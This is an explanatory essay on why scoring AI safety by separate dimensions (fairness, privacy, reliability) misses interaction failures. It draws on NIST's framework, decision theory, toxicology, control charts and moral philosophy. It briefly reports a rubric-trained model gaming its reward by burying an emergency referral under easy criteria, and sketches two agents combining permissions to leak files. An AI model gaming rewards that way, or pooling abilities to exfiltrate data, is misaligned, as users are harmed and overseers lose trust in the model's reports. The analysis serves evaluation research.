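# Scoring AI safety by separate dimensions, and the failures that separate scores miss

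## What it means to score safety by separate dimensions

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually decide whether a system is acceptable by assessing several qualities, called dimensions, separately. These include whether the system treats groups of people fairly, protects personal data, and gives correct answers consistently. Evaluators give each dimension its own test, score, and pass mark. This procedure relies on the assumption that a system that passes on every dimension is acceptable as a whole, which none of the separate tests checks.

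Separate scores can miss a serious failure, as an invented case shows. Suppose a city runs a chatbot that advises residents on welfare benefits. The privacy test checks that the chatbot never asks about health and stores nothing after a conversation ends. For fairness, testers write pairs of questions that differ only in a detail hinting at disability, age or ethnicity, and check that the answers match. For reliability, they ask it several hundred questions with known answers, ten times each, and check that every reply is definite and correct. The chatbot passes all three tests. Then a man with multiple sclerosis asks whether he must attend weekly job-search appointments to keep his payment, and mentions that hospital visits leave him exhausted. Everyone must attend unless a doctor certifies them unfit for work. The chatbot asks nothing about his health and tells him firmly that he must attend,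 as it would tell anyone else. He never learns of the exemption, misses two appointments and loses the payment.

If the adviser had asked about his health, the exemption would have come up. He would probably have found it himself if the adviser had reacted to the remark about the hospital or included an "unless" in its answer. The harm occurs only when all three traits are present, and the testers had good reasons to want each of them.

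### Why evaluators split safety up

The simplest reason to score safety by separate dimensions is that each dimension needs its own measure. Fairness in general has no unit, though a narrow version of it can be measured. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives one such measure, the largest gap in a model's accuracy between any two groups of people. Privacy needs a different test, such as an attack in which the tester tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, follows the usual practice of using a separate group of datasets for each dimension, in this case privacy, ethics, fairness and adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up when someone deliberately manipulates its input).

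Listing separate dimensions also makes it easier to divide the work of assessing safety among different staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use very capable AI. The framework has sixteen components, including privacy, compliance, cybersecurity, testing and auditability (OCC, 2026). A large bank already has staff for most of these.

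Separate scores also make comparisons more informative. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) compares several training methods on five separate dimensions, and most of the methods do well on one or two and do worse on the others as a result. A single average would have hidden that pattern. Separate scores also let an auditor find the item that decided a disputed verdict. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes this case for written scoring criteria, which split a judgement into "interpretable, auditable components".

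Cresswell's paper argues that studying one or two qualities in isolation is insufficient, but it still recommends testing each quality separately. It advises practitioners to have a metric and, where possible, an automated test for every relevant quality, and to rerun them all after each change.

### The NIST framework and its warning

An official list of this kind comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector that build or use AI. Its chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

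- validity and reliability: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs
- explainability and interpretability: they can also learn how it works and what its output means
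- privacy: it respects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data
- fairness: its makers and users keep harmful bias and discrimination in check

NIST gives some of the seven characteristics a broader role than others. It treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics, and it relates accountability and transparency to all the others.

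The chapter then warns that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness". NIST's reasons are that trade-offs are usually involved, the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, and their importance varies with the situation. NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST (2023) states that the framework's recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist".

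The warning is narrower than it may seem. NIST's examples of undesirable systems are one that is secure but unfair, one that is accurate but opaque, and one that is inaccurate but secure, private and transparent. Each falls short on at least one of the seven characteristics, so an evaluator with a pass mark on every characteristic would catch it. The benefits adviser is a different kind of case. The framework comes closer to it in the executive summary, where NIST observes that risks can emerge from the interplay between a system's technical aspects and how people use it, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the social setting. But this observation is general, and NIST gives no worked case.

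The list is not final either, and what an official list covers is partly a political decision. NIST first released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it, according to the framework's overview page. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Two ways of putting the scores back together

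A row of scores is not yet a decision. Under the all-must-pass rule, evaluators accept a system only if it reaches the pass mark on every dimension. Under a weighted sum, they multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and compare the total with a single threshold. The two rules can disagree completely. Take three dimensions scored from 0 to 100, a pass mark of 70 on each, and a threshold of 80 for the weighted total:

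| | Fairness | Privacy | Reliability | All-must-pass rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| System A | 95 | 95 | 60 | reject | 28.5 + 28.5 + 24 = 81, accept |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 75 | accept | 22.5 + 22.5 + 30 = 75, reject |

System A has the higher total even though reliability, its weak point, carries the largest weight. If *w* is the weight on reliability and the other two dimensions share the rest, A's total is 95 − 35*w* and B's is always 75, so B overtakes A only when *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

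The right rule depends on whether strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. It often can for price and speed, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that it cannot for trustworthiness. The paper borrows this reasoning from the capabilities approach in political philosophy, according to which people should have enough of each of several goods, and the goods should not be averaged. The paper accepts that composite scores are useful summaries but notes that they can obscure a failure on a single dimension. NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics tends to support the same view.

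The all-must-pass rule is crude too. If the pass mark is 70, it rejects a system for scoring 69 on one dimension but treats a 71 as no worse than 100, and it cannot rank two systems that both fail. It also separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones correctly only if the score needed on one dimension does not depend on the scores on the others.

Both rules use only the scores, so two systems with identical scores get the same verdict, no matter how differently their traits combine in use. If the benefits adviser scores 90 on each dimension, it passes under either rule.

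### Trade-off, compensation, omission and interaction failure

Writers on this subject use words such as "interaction" and "tension" for several different problems. Separate scores reveal some of these problems and hide others, so it matters which one a writer means.

A trade-off exists when improving one dimension makes another worse, as when a privacy technique lowers a model's accuracy for minority groups. Cresswell attributes this to the usual method for private training, which caps the influence of any one record. The records that lose the most influence tend to come from groups under-represented in the data. Anyone who scores both privacy and fairness will see the fairness score fall. Cresswell finds some such conflict for every pair among five qualities, in both directions, and calls them all interactions. Most are trade-offs in the sense used here. *Causality Is Key to Understand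 and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) notes that qualities can also help each other: explainability can help fairness, and privacy can support robustness.

Compensation occurs when high scores on easy items offset failure on an important one in the total. For example, a medical chatbot earns points for advising rest and fluids but misses that the patient needs an ambulance. The failure is visible in the separate scores but hidden in the weighted sum. Requiring a pass on every dimension prevents compensation between dimensions, but not within a dimension, whose score is often an average over hundreds of test questions.

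An omission is a harm that no dimension on the list measures. In NIST's example, a system's predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities cannot use it. If no score measures accessibility, combining the scores cannot reveal this problem, so someone has to add a test for it.

The remaining kind is interaction failure, in which every dimension or part passes alone but their combination, or their combination with the setting, is unacceptable. The benefits adviser is such a case, and its failure can't be detected from the separate scores or any total of them. The reliability test can fairly be called too narrow, since it didn't include claimants who leave out a relevant fact, and the city would surely add such questions after the harm. But those questions would test firmness together with reticence, not reliability by itself, because the same firm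 manner does no damage in an adviser that asks about health. The line between an omission and an interaction failure therefore blurs in hindsight, but the difference matters in practice beforehand. Testers can look for missing qualities by asking the people the system affects, whereas the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven characteristics make 21 pairs and 35 triples, even before counting the settings.

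### When the score becomes a training target

The scores discussed so far describe a finished system. Developers also train models on scores, and the rule for combining them then affects the system that training produces.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out behaviour and training strengthens whatever gets a higher numerical reward. A programmer can write the reward rule by hand for a board game, but nobody can do so for good advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers instead. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*,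 call the preference model core to the process and complain that very little information about such models exists.

A learned preference model returns one number without reasons. A rubric is meant to supply those reasons. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and someone checks an answer against each one. In training, the checker is normally a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion or which of two answers is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes both formats. A judge that simply picks the better of two whole answers gives an overall judgement, a single verdict not built up from separate scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which capable judges made evaluation cheap to scale but showed systematic biases.

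The most common way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted sum, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields. The judge marks each criterion 1 or 0, and criteria for behaviour to avoid have negative weights. The program multiplies each mark by its weight, adds the products, divides by the total of the positive weights and keeps the result between 0 and 1. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets four easy ones but omits the emergency referral required by the fifth scores 0.8.

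An evaluator who sees a few such answers might not worry about the lost fifth of the score. The problem is more serious in training, which keeps reinforcing whatever earns points. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same number of points, and the reminder is far easier to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about incentives and does not claim to prove where training must end up. It reproduces one answer from a model trained this way, in which the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The paper proposes combining the two rules. Criteria are sorted into a few groups, each group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold, and the group scores are added together, so one group can still compensate for another.

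### Qualities and parts

Evaluators also divide systems by part. The benefits adviser might consist of a language model, a memory, a database of rules and a tool that files claims; other systems have separate channels for images and text. Testers can check each part alone and then join them.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has two abilities and one forbidden outcome that requires both. For example, if one agent can read claimants' files and another can send messages outside the city's network, each is harmless alone, but together they can leak the files. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that computer security researchers have long studied attackers who combine individually harmless permissions.

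This result applies to qualities only by analogy. A tester can run a memory without a tool and then connect the two, but can't run the adviser's fairness separately from its privacy. Both describe how one system behaves, so measuring either requires running the whole system. When two safe parts become dangerous together, the case shows that checks on parts can miss what the combined parts do, but not that a system with good scores for fairness, privacy and reliability will hurt anyone. Evidence for that has to come from a whole system that passed on its qualities and still did harm. The benefits adviser can't provide it because it is an invented example.

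## The mathematics of separate pass marks

Mathematics can show exactly when separate pass marks are enough, though it can't supply a real system that passed its tests and did harm. Each system can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its scores. With two dimensions, fairness on the horizontal axis and privacy on the vertical, every possible system lies in a square, and the acceptable ones fill some region of it. A pass mark on fairness is a vertical line and a pass mark on privacy is a horizontal one, so the systems that pass both fill the rectangle in the top right corner. With three dimensions the rectangle becomes a box, and mathematicians use the word "box" for any number of dimensions. Moving the pass marks makes the box larger or smaller but never gives it a slanted or curved side.

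### When pass marks are enough

Swapping scores between acceptable systems tests whether the acceptable region is a box. If it is, a system with the fairness score of one acceptable system and the privacy score of another must also be acceptable, because each of its scores has already cleared the mark. The reverse also holds, provided that a higher score never makes a system worse. Suppose every such swap gives an acceptable combination of scores, and each pass mark is set at the lowest score that any acceptable system has on that dimension. Repeated swaps then lead to a system with all these lowest scores, and it is acceptable. Any other system that passes every mark scores at least as well on every dimension, so it is acceptable too. Separate pass marks therefore suffice exactly when the score needed on one dimension does not depend on the scores on the others.

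The swap fails when a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the city can accept more wrong answers from its benefits adviser if the adviser hands doubtful cases to human staff. An adviser that scores 70 on reliability and 95 on referral is then acceptable, and so is one with those scores reversed, but a swap can produce an adviser that scores 70 on both, which is not acceptable. The two agents in Spera's proof also fail the test, because each lacks one of the two dangerous abilities and a swap can produce an agent that has both.

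The resulting error can be large. Suppose an evaluator will tolerate shortfalls from a perfect 100 as long as they total no more than 40 points. With two dimensions, the acceptable region is a triangle with an area of 800. Separate pass marks accept a box, and the largest box that fits inside the triangle has marks of 80 and 80 and an area of 400, so these strict marks reject half the acceptable region. With *n* dimensions, the largest box fills *n*!/*n*ⁿ of the region, which is 22 per cent for three dimensions and 0.6 per cent for seven. Looser marks can accept systems that should fail. A mark of 60 on each of seven dimensions admits a system whose shortfalls total 280 points. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the space of scores, so these percentages don't measure how many products an evaluator would wrongly reject.

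All this assumes that the scores are enough to determine whether a system is acceptable. If they aren't, no region of scores, whatever its shape, can separate all the acceptable systems from the unacceptable ones, and the evaluator needs to measure something new.

### When a sum is valid

A weighted sum has a slanted boundary, so it can accept the adviser with scores of 70 and 95 and reject the one with 70 and 70. It also depends on a condition that the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. Smith and Dyer (2021) restate it in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, where they say that an additive score over three or more attributes exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that, for every group of attributes, the ranking of alternatives that differ only within the group must stay the same whatever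 level the other attributes are fixed at. For example, an evaluator who would give up ten points of privacy for five of reliability when fairness is 90 must accept the same exchange when fairness is 40.

Independence in this sense does not justify separate pass marks. It allows a gain on one dimension to offset a loss on another, and requires only that the size of the gain needed does not depend on the scores on the remaining dimensions. Under separate pass marks, no gain elsewhere can offset a score below its mark.

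Mutual preferential independence also doesn't guarantee that adding the separate scores gives the right ranking. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of yearly consumption. These preferences meet the condition, and the correct additive score adds the logarithms of the three factors. But an analyst who asks about each attribute separately will probably add the factors themselves, which can reverse a ranking. At equal consumption, 12.5 years at a quality of 0.5 has a higher product than 50 years at a quality of 0.2, by 1.77 to 1.41. If the analyst rescales quality and the root of length to run from 0 to 1 over Smith and Dyer's ranges and weights them equally, the longer life scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.44. A safety evaluator who averages scores from unrelated tests runs the same risk.

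A score can also include an interaction explicitly. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, uses a further condition, utility independence: a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute do not change with the level of the others. If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the overall score must take the form

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k* *k*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂

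where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the separate scores from 0 to 1 and the *k*s are constants. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ sum to 1, the last term vanishes and a weighted sum remains. If they sum to less, the term is positive and rewards having both qualities. With *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.2, for instance, *k* comes to 15. A system that is perfect on one dimension and worst on the other gets 0.2, while one that is halfway on both gets 0.35. An equally weighted sum would give both systems 0.5.

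In one of Keeney's examples, two researchers, Yntema and Klem, asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a more flexible formula, with eight constants for the three factors, and were satisfied with how well its choices matched the pilots' own on forty pairs of situations. Such a formula requires many judgements because it needs a constant for every combination of best and worst levels, or 128 constants for seven dimensions. Keeney considers the simpler additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more attributes, and often good approximations even where the conditions don't hold exactly.

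### Small exposures that add up

Toxicologists have worked for decades on a case in which every measurement passes and the whole fails. Regulators set a limit for each chemical, but people take in many chemicals together. The hazard index divides each exposure by its limit and adds the results:

HI = *E*₁/*L*₁ + *E*₂/*L*₂ + … + *E*ₙ/*L*ₙ

A total above 1 is a warning. Eight chemicals, each at half its limit, give 8 × 0.5 = 4, although each would pass if checked separately. According to *Methods Used or Proposed by Other Agencies*, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists first discussed its procedure for workplace mixtures in 1963, and it still adds these ratios for substances that act on the same organ system.

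The sum can correspond to a real effect, as Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) showed in *Something from "nothing"*. They tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A and genistein, on yeast genetically modified to change colour when a chemical activates an oestrogen receptor. They measured each chemical's effect over a range of concentrations, then mixed the eight in proportion to potency so that none would dominate. The mixture had a substantial effect even though every chemical in it was below its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest tested dose whose effect does not differ significantly from that of no dose.

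Kortenkamp describes the design in more detail in *Endocrine Disruption*. The team estimated the concentration at which each of the eight chemicals would produce 1 per cent of the greatest possible effect, then used half of it. If the full 1 per cent concentration counts as the limit, the mixture's hazard index is 4. The separate effects were too small to measure. Adding them up gave far too low a prediction, whereas adding the doses, adjusted for potency, predicted the mixture's effect very well. The two methods give different results because the curve relating dose to effect is S-shaped. On a standard curve with a slope of 2, half of the 1 per cent dose produces an effect of about 0.25 per cent, and eight such effects sum to 2 per cent. But eight half doses of interchangeable chemicals amount to four times the 1 per cent dose, which produces an effect of about 14 per cent.

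Toxicologists would say that these chemicals do *not* interact, because they reserve "interaction" for a departure from the additive prediction. Under the definition used here, the mixture is still an interaction failure. The difference matters because someone who looks only for synergies will miss this kind of failure. Kortenkamp complained that researchers in his field concentrated so much on synergy that they forgot about additive effects.

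The experiment also casts doubt on whether a pass means there is no effect. In a separate test of the pesticide ingredient o,p′-DDT, Kortenkamp found that the no-observed-effect concentration corresponded to about 9 per cent of the maximum effect, which the test was too noisy to detect. Similarly, an AI evaluator who finds no significant failure in a few hundred questions may have missed a real one, and several such undetected failures may add up.

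Kortenkamp accepted that results from one test do not carry over to another, so the yeast results cannot be assumed to hold in the human body. In *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005) repeated the exercise with five oestrogenic chemicals in live male minnows, and the curves for single chemicals again accurately predicted the mixture's effect. In a later review, *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, Kortenkamp judged the evidence for dose addition good within a single category of hormone disruptors.

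In a set of laboratory studies described in the mixtures guidance of the EPA, the US environmental regulator, chemicals with different targets or mechanisms had no joint effect at a tenth or a third of their individual no-adverse-effect levels. The guidance recommends adding doses for chemicals that act similarly and combining probabilities of harm for those that act independently. Under the second method, many acceptable risks can total an unacceptable one if a lower dose makes a cancer rarer but no milder, whereas the mixture may be harmless if a lower dose makes the effect itself trivial. The EPA calls the evidence for either kind of addition "not strong".

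The agency nevertheless gave the hazard index legal force in April 2024, in its drinking-water rule for PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. EPA (2024) set a limit of 1 on the index for any mixture of two or more of four named PFAS. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records a proposal of 18 May 2026 to rescind the mixture limit and three individual limits. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that the agency had not finalised the proposal by 21 November.

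The hazard index works because the chemicals share a target and because dividing each exposure by its limit puts them on one scale. AI dimensions have no common scale by default. Shortfalls in privacy and fairness add up only if they contribute to the same harm, for example by making the same claimants give up on their application. An evaluator who wants to use the index first has to show that the shortfalls contribute to the same harm and can be put on one scale.

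### Normal readings in an abnormal combination

A combination of two measurements can also be wrong when neither is high. Factories monitor measurements with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean. ISO (2020), the international standards body, says the usual practice is to chart each characteristic separately, and warns that this can mislead when the characteristics are highly correlated.

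Suppose the city counts how many claimants mention an illness to the benefits adviser each week, and how many the adviser tells about the medical exemption. The counts normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One week the first is two standard deviations above its mean and the second is two below. Each count is within its three-sigma limits, but together they suggest that the adviser has stopped telling ill people about the exemption.

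Hotelling's T-squared, a statistic for such cases, measures how far a point lies from the mean after allowing for correlation. SAS's *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the general formula, which for two standardised measures *x* and *y* with correlation *r* reduces to

T² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²)

For the point (2, −2) this is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. For (2, 2), a busy week in which both counts rise, it is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2. If the counts follow a normal distribution with known mean and correlation, a cut-off of 11.8 raises a false alarm in 0.27 per cent of weeks, the same rate as a single three-sigma chart. The point (2, −2) scores so high because its two counts differ by 4. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so 4 is nearly nine standard deviations from its mean.

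Separate limits can also flag normal readings. The point (3.2, 3.2) breaches both limits, yet its T² is only 10.8. The limits form a box, but normal readings of correlated measures fill a long, narrow ellipse running from corner to corner. Correlation also matters when developers train a model on several scores, because the covariance between scores helps determine which of them rise together.

T-squared detects unusual results, which are not necessarily harmful. The point (−2, 2) also scores 80, and it describes a week in which few claimants mention illness but the adviser explains the exemption to many people anyway. The extra explanations may be tedious, but nobody loses a payment. If the adviser has never explained the exemption to anyone, however, its silence is normal and triggers no alarm. When there is an alarm, Minitab's *What is a multivariate control chart?* notes that it does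 not show which variable or combination of variables caused it, so somebody still has to investigate.

### Fair by race, fair by gender

The hazard index and T-squared both start from the measurements that the separate checks already use and combine them better. Sometimes those measurements don't contain the answer at all. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a small example. Half of a population is black and half white, half of each race is male and half female, and a program accepts an applicant only if that applicant is a black man or a white woman:

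| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares acceptance rates by race or by gender finds them equal, yet Black women have no chance of acceptance. The totals in the right-hand column and the bottom row would be the same if the program accepted half of every crossed group at random, so no formula applied to those totals can distinguish the two programs. The auditor must count acceptances in each crossed group. Kearns and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

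The example is deliberately extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making a program fair often satisfied the test for each attribute separately but left substantial unfairness in groups defined by combinations of attributes. Both checks in the example measure fairness, so it shows a failure within one dimension, but the arithmetic would be the same for any two traits that are harmful only in combination.

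Checking the crossed groups is hard. Kearns and colleagues count 2^*d* groups that an auditor can define by combining *d* protected attributes. The amount of data required grows only in proportion to *d*, so the main obstacle is finding the worst-treated group. They prove that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no fast method is likely to solve in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, and the team used them to train programs with roughly equal false-positive rates across a very large family of groups defined by 18 attributes.

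But an auditor can't demand equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect program treats badly the group made up of the people it is wrong about. Somebody has to decide in advance which combinations matter, since the mathematics doesn't determine which ones do.

### What separate failure rates leave open

Two separate failure rates do not determine how often both failures occur together. Suppose the benefits adviser answers wrongly in 5 per cent of conversations and fails to offer a human contact in 5 per cent. A claimant who gets a wrong answer and a phone number can still recover, so the serious harm occurs when both failures happen in the same conversation. In 10,000 conversations there are 500 of each failure. These may never overlap or may overlap completely, so the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 5 per cent. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.25 per cent,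 or 25 conversations, but hard cases tend to cause several problems at once, and the joint rate is then higher.

For milder harms, where any one failure is bad enough, the evaluator instead needs the share of conversations with at least one failure. If seven dimensions each have a failure rate of 5 per cent, that share can be anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the failures were independent, it would be about 30 per cent. Kortenkamp makes the same calculation for a hundred chemicals that act independently. Each produces 1 per cent of the maximum effect, and together they produce 63 per cent.

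Evaluators can close much of this gap with little effort by scoring every dimension on the same conversations and recording the results side by side, so that they can count the overlaps. The usual practice, which *Decomposed Trust* follows, is to give each dimension its own set of test questions. The wrong answers and the missing contacts then come from different conversations, so the data contain no overlaps to count.

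### How many combinations there are to check

NIST's seven characteristics form 21 pairs, 35 triples and enough larger groups to make 2⁷ − 7 − 1 = 120 combinations of two or more. A framework with sixteen components, such as the one the US bank regulator gives its examiners, has 120 pairs alone and 65,519 combinations of two or more.

Most of these combinations may not matter, and software engineers have evidence for a version of this claim. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known software failures. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one earlier study, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of 109 flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions.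 In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and concludes that testing all combinations of four to six settings gives very strong assurance.

Such testing also requires far fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test covers many combinations at once. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 48,450,000 four-way combinations of values. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests would cover them all.

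This result doesn't transfer directly to AI safety scores, for three reasons. First, testers can set a device's inputs to any values they like, but they can't set an adviser's fairness to "low" and its privacy to "high". Second, the method works best when each input has a few distinct values, or when testers can sort its values into a few classes that behave alike, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may suit software less well if failures depend on the order of events. Both limits may apply to conversations, which consist of free text in a particular order. Third, a low share of complex failures doesn't show how severe those failures are. The benefits adviser's failure requires uniform treatment, reticence, firmness and a claimant who leaves out his diagnosis, so a programme that tested only pairs could miss it.

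Showing that high-order interactions are negligible for a class of AI systems would require a long record of failures in similar systems, with each failure reduced to the smallest set of conditions that reproduces it. If no failure in the record needed more than three conditions, testing combinations of four would be a reasonable target. Ordinary incident reports rarely identify the smallest set. Even for medical devices, where a regulator collects the reports, 233 of the 342 software-related recalls contained too little information to count the conditions.

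## Arguments from ethics and law against judging values one at a time

In moral philosophy, the simplest account of how moral considerations combine is a weighted sum, in which each relevant feature of an act counts for or against it by a fixed amount and the total determines whether the act is right or wrong. Decision theorists such as Keeney worked out when such a sum is valid. Whether harm, consent, fairness and privacy meet those conditions is partly an ethical question. Judges face this question too, because the law often lists protected interests separately.

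### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels did this in 1975 to attack the view that killing a patient is worse than letting the patient die. Brown (2020) retells his example in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't by itself make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

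Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called this pattern a contrast argument and objected to a step that its users leave unstated. Spelled out, Rachels's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. The two men's acts are equally wrong.
3. If a difference matters in one pair of cases, it matters equally in every other pair.
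4. Therefore killing is no worse than letting die in euthanasia either.

Kagan argues against premise 3. The premise would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of contributions from its separate features, and if no feature could change the size or direction of another's contribution. If either assumption is false, a feature may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

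Self-defence shows how this could happen. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the harm done, multiplied by 2 for killing and by 1 for letting die, and then by 0 if the victim is an attacker whose death is the only way to save one's own life. If the harm is 10, killing a stranger scores 20 and letting a stranger die scores 10, but both acts score 0 when the victim is such an attacker. A philosopher who compared only the attacker cases would conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters, while one who compared only the stranger cases would conclude that killing always makes an act worse.

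Kagan's objection therefore applies to both sides of the euthanasia dispute. It shows only that a single pair of cases can't settle whether killing is worse than letting die. The same caution applies to testing. Suppose the city's testers let the benefits adviser ask about health, try it on several hundred healthy claimants, and see no change in the quality of its advice. They would be wrong to infer that its usual silence about health is harmless for everyone.

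### Organic unities and holism about reasons

G. E. Moore had warned against adding up values much earlier, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. His main example was a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives and mere awareness each have little value, but that awareness of beauty is among the best things there are.

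A view that Brown takes from Kant makes the structure easier to see. On this view it is good for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Some invented numbers fit it:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 9 | 1 |
| Vicious person | −5 | −2 |

Happiness adds 8 to the value of the virtuous life and subtracts 3 from the value of the vicious one. No single value for happiness fits both rows, however it is weighted, because the sign changes as well as the size.

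Jonathan Dancy made a related claim about reasons for action, which he defended at length in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). According to his holism, a feature that is a reason to do something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then learn that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you. This differs from a case where I need the book to prop up a collapsing shelf, because there the borrowing is still a reason to return it, but my need for the book outweighs it.

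Moore thought each part keeps its own value, and the whole gains or loses value because of how the parts go together. Dancy thought the contribution of the part itself changes. On either view, an evaluator's score for one quality, measured in one setting, may not carry over to another. The benefits adviser's reticence about health is a merit when someone asks about office opening hours, but it is part of the reason the man with multiple sclerosis loses his payment.

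### Whether a finer description restores the sum

Some philosophers reply that the features in these examples are just described too coarsely. "I borrowed the book from you" is an unreliable reason, but "I borrowed the book from its rightful owner" may count the same way everywhere. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its features, and admits that this view is unpopular among ethicists and economists. Schwarz starts from ultimate bearers of value, which are things a person wants for their own sake, such as freedom from pain.

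Brown gives a more technical reply. People who reject addition usually assume that it requires the value of "virtuous and happy" to equal the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "happy". That formula fails regardless of Kant's argument, because statements can overlap and the formula counts their shared content twice. For example, "happy and happy" means the same as "happy", but the formula makes it worth twice as much, which is possible only if happiness is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, every other statement would also be worth nothing.

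Brown's corrected rule adds the value of "virtuous" to the value of whatever else the whole contains, which in logic is the statement "if virtuous, then happy". The numbers in the table can then be sums:

- virtuous and happy: 9 for "virtuous" plus 0 for "if virtuous, then happy" makes 9
- virtuous and unhappy: 9 plus −8 for "if virtuous, then unhappy" makes 1
- vicious and happy: −8 for "vicious" plus 3 for "if vicious, then happy" makes −5
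- vicious and unhappy: −8 plus 6 for "if vicious, then unhappy" makes −2

So Kant's view is compatible with addition. Brown argues that almost any set of values for whole situations can be rebuilt in this way, provided that value has a meaningful zero and unit.

This rescue works, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to score the parts first, because each added statement describes a combination, and the right number for it could only be found by starting from the values of the wholes. Brown similarly concludes that additivity is a substantial claim only when parts can exist on their own, as a bicycle pedal can. It has little significance for a property such as redness, which only occurs as some particular shade. A system's fairness is more like redness, since any system that has it also has some degree of privacy and reliability. The claim that such qualities "add up, if you describe them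 properly" is therefore probably true, but it gives the evaluator almost no information. For components that a tester can run alone, such as a memory or a tool, the same claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

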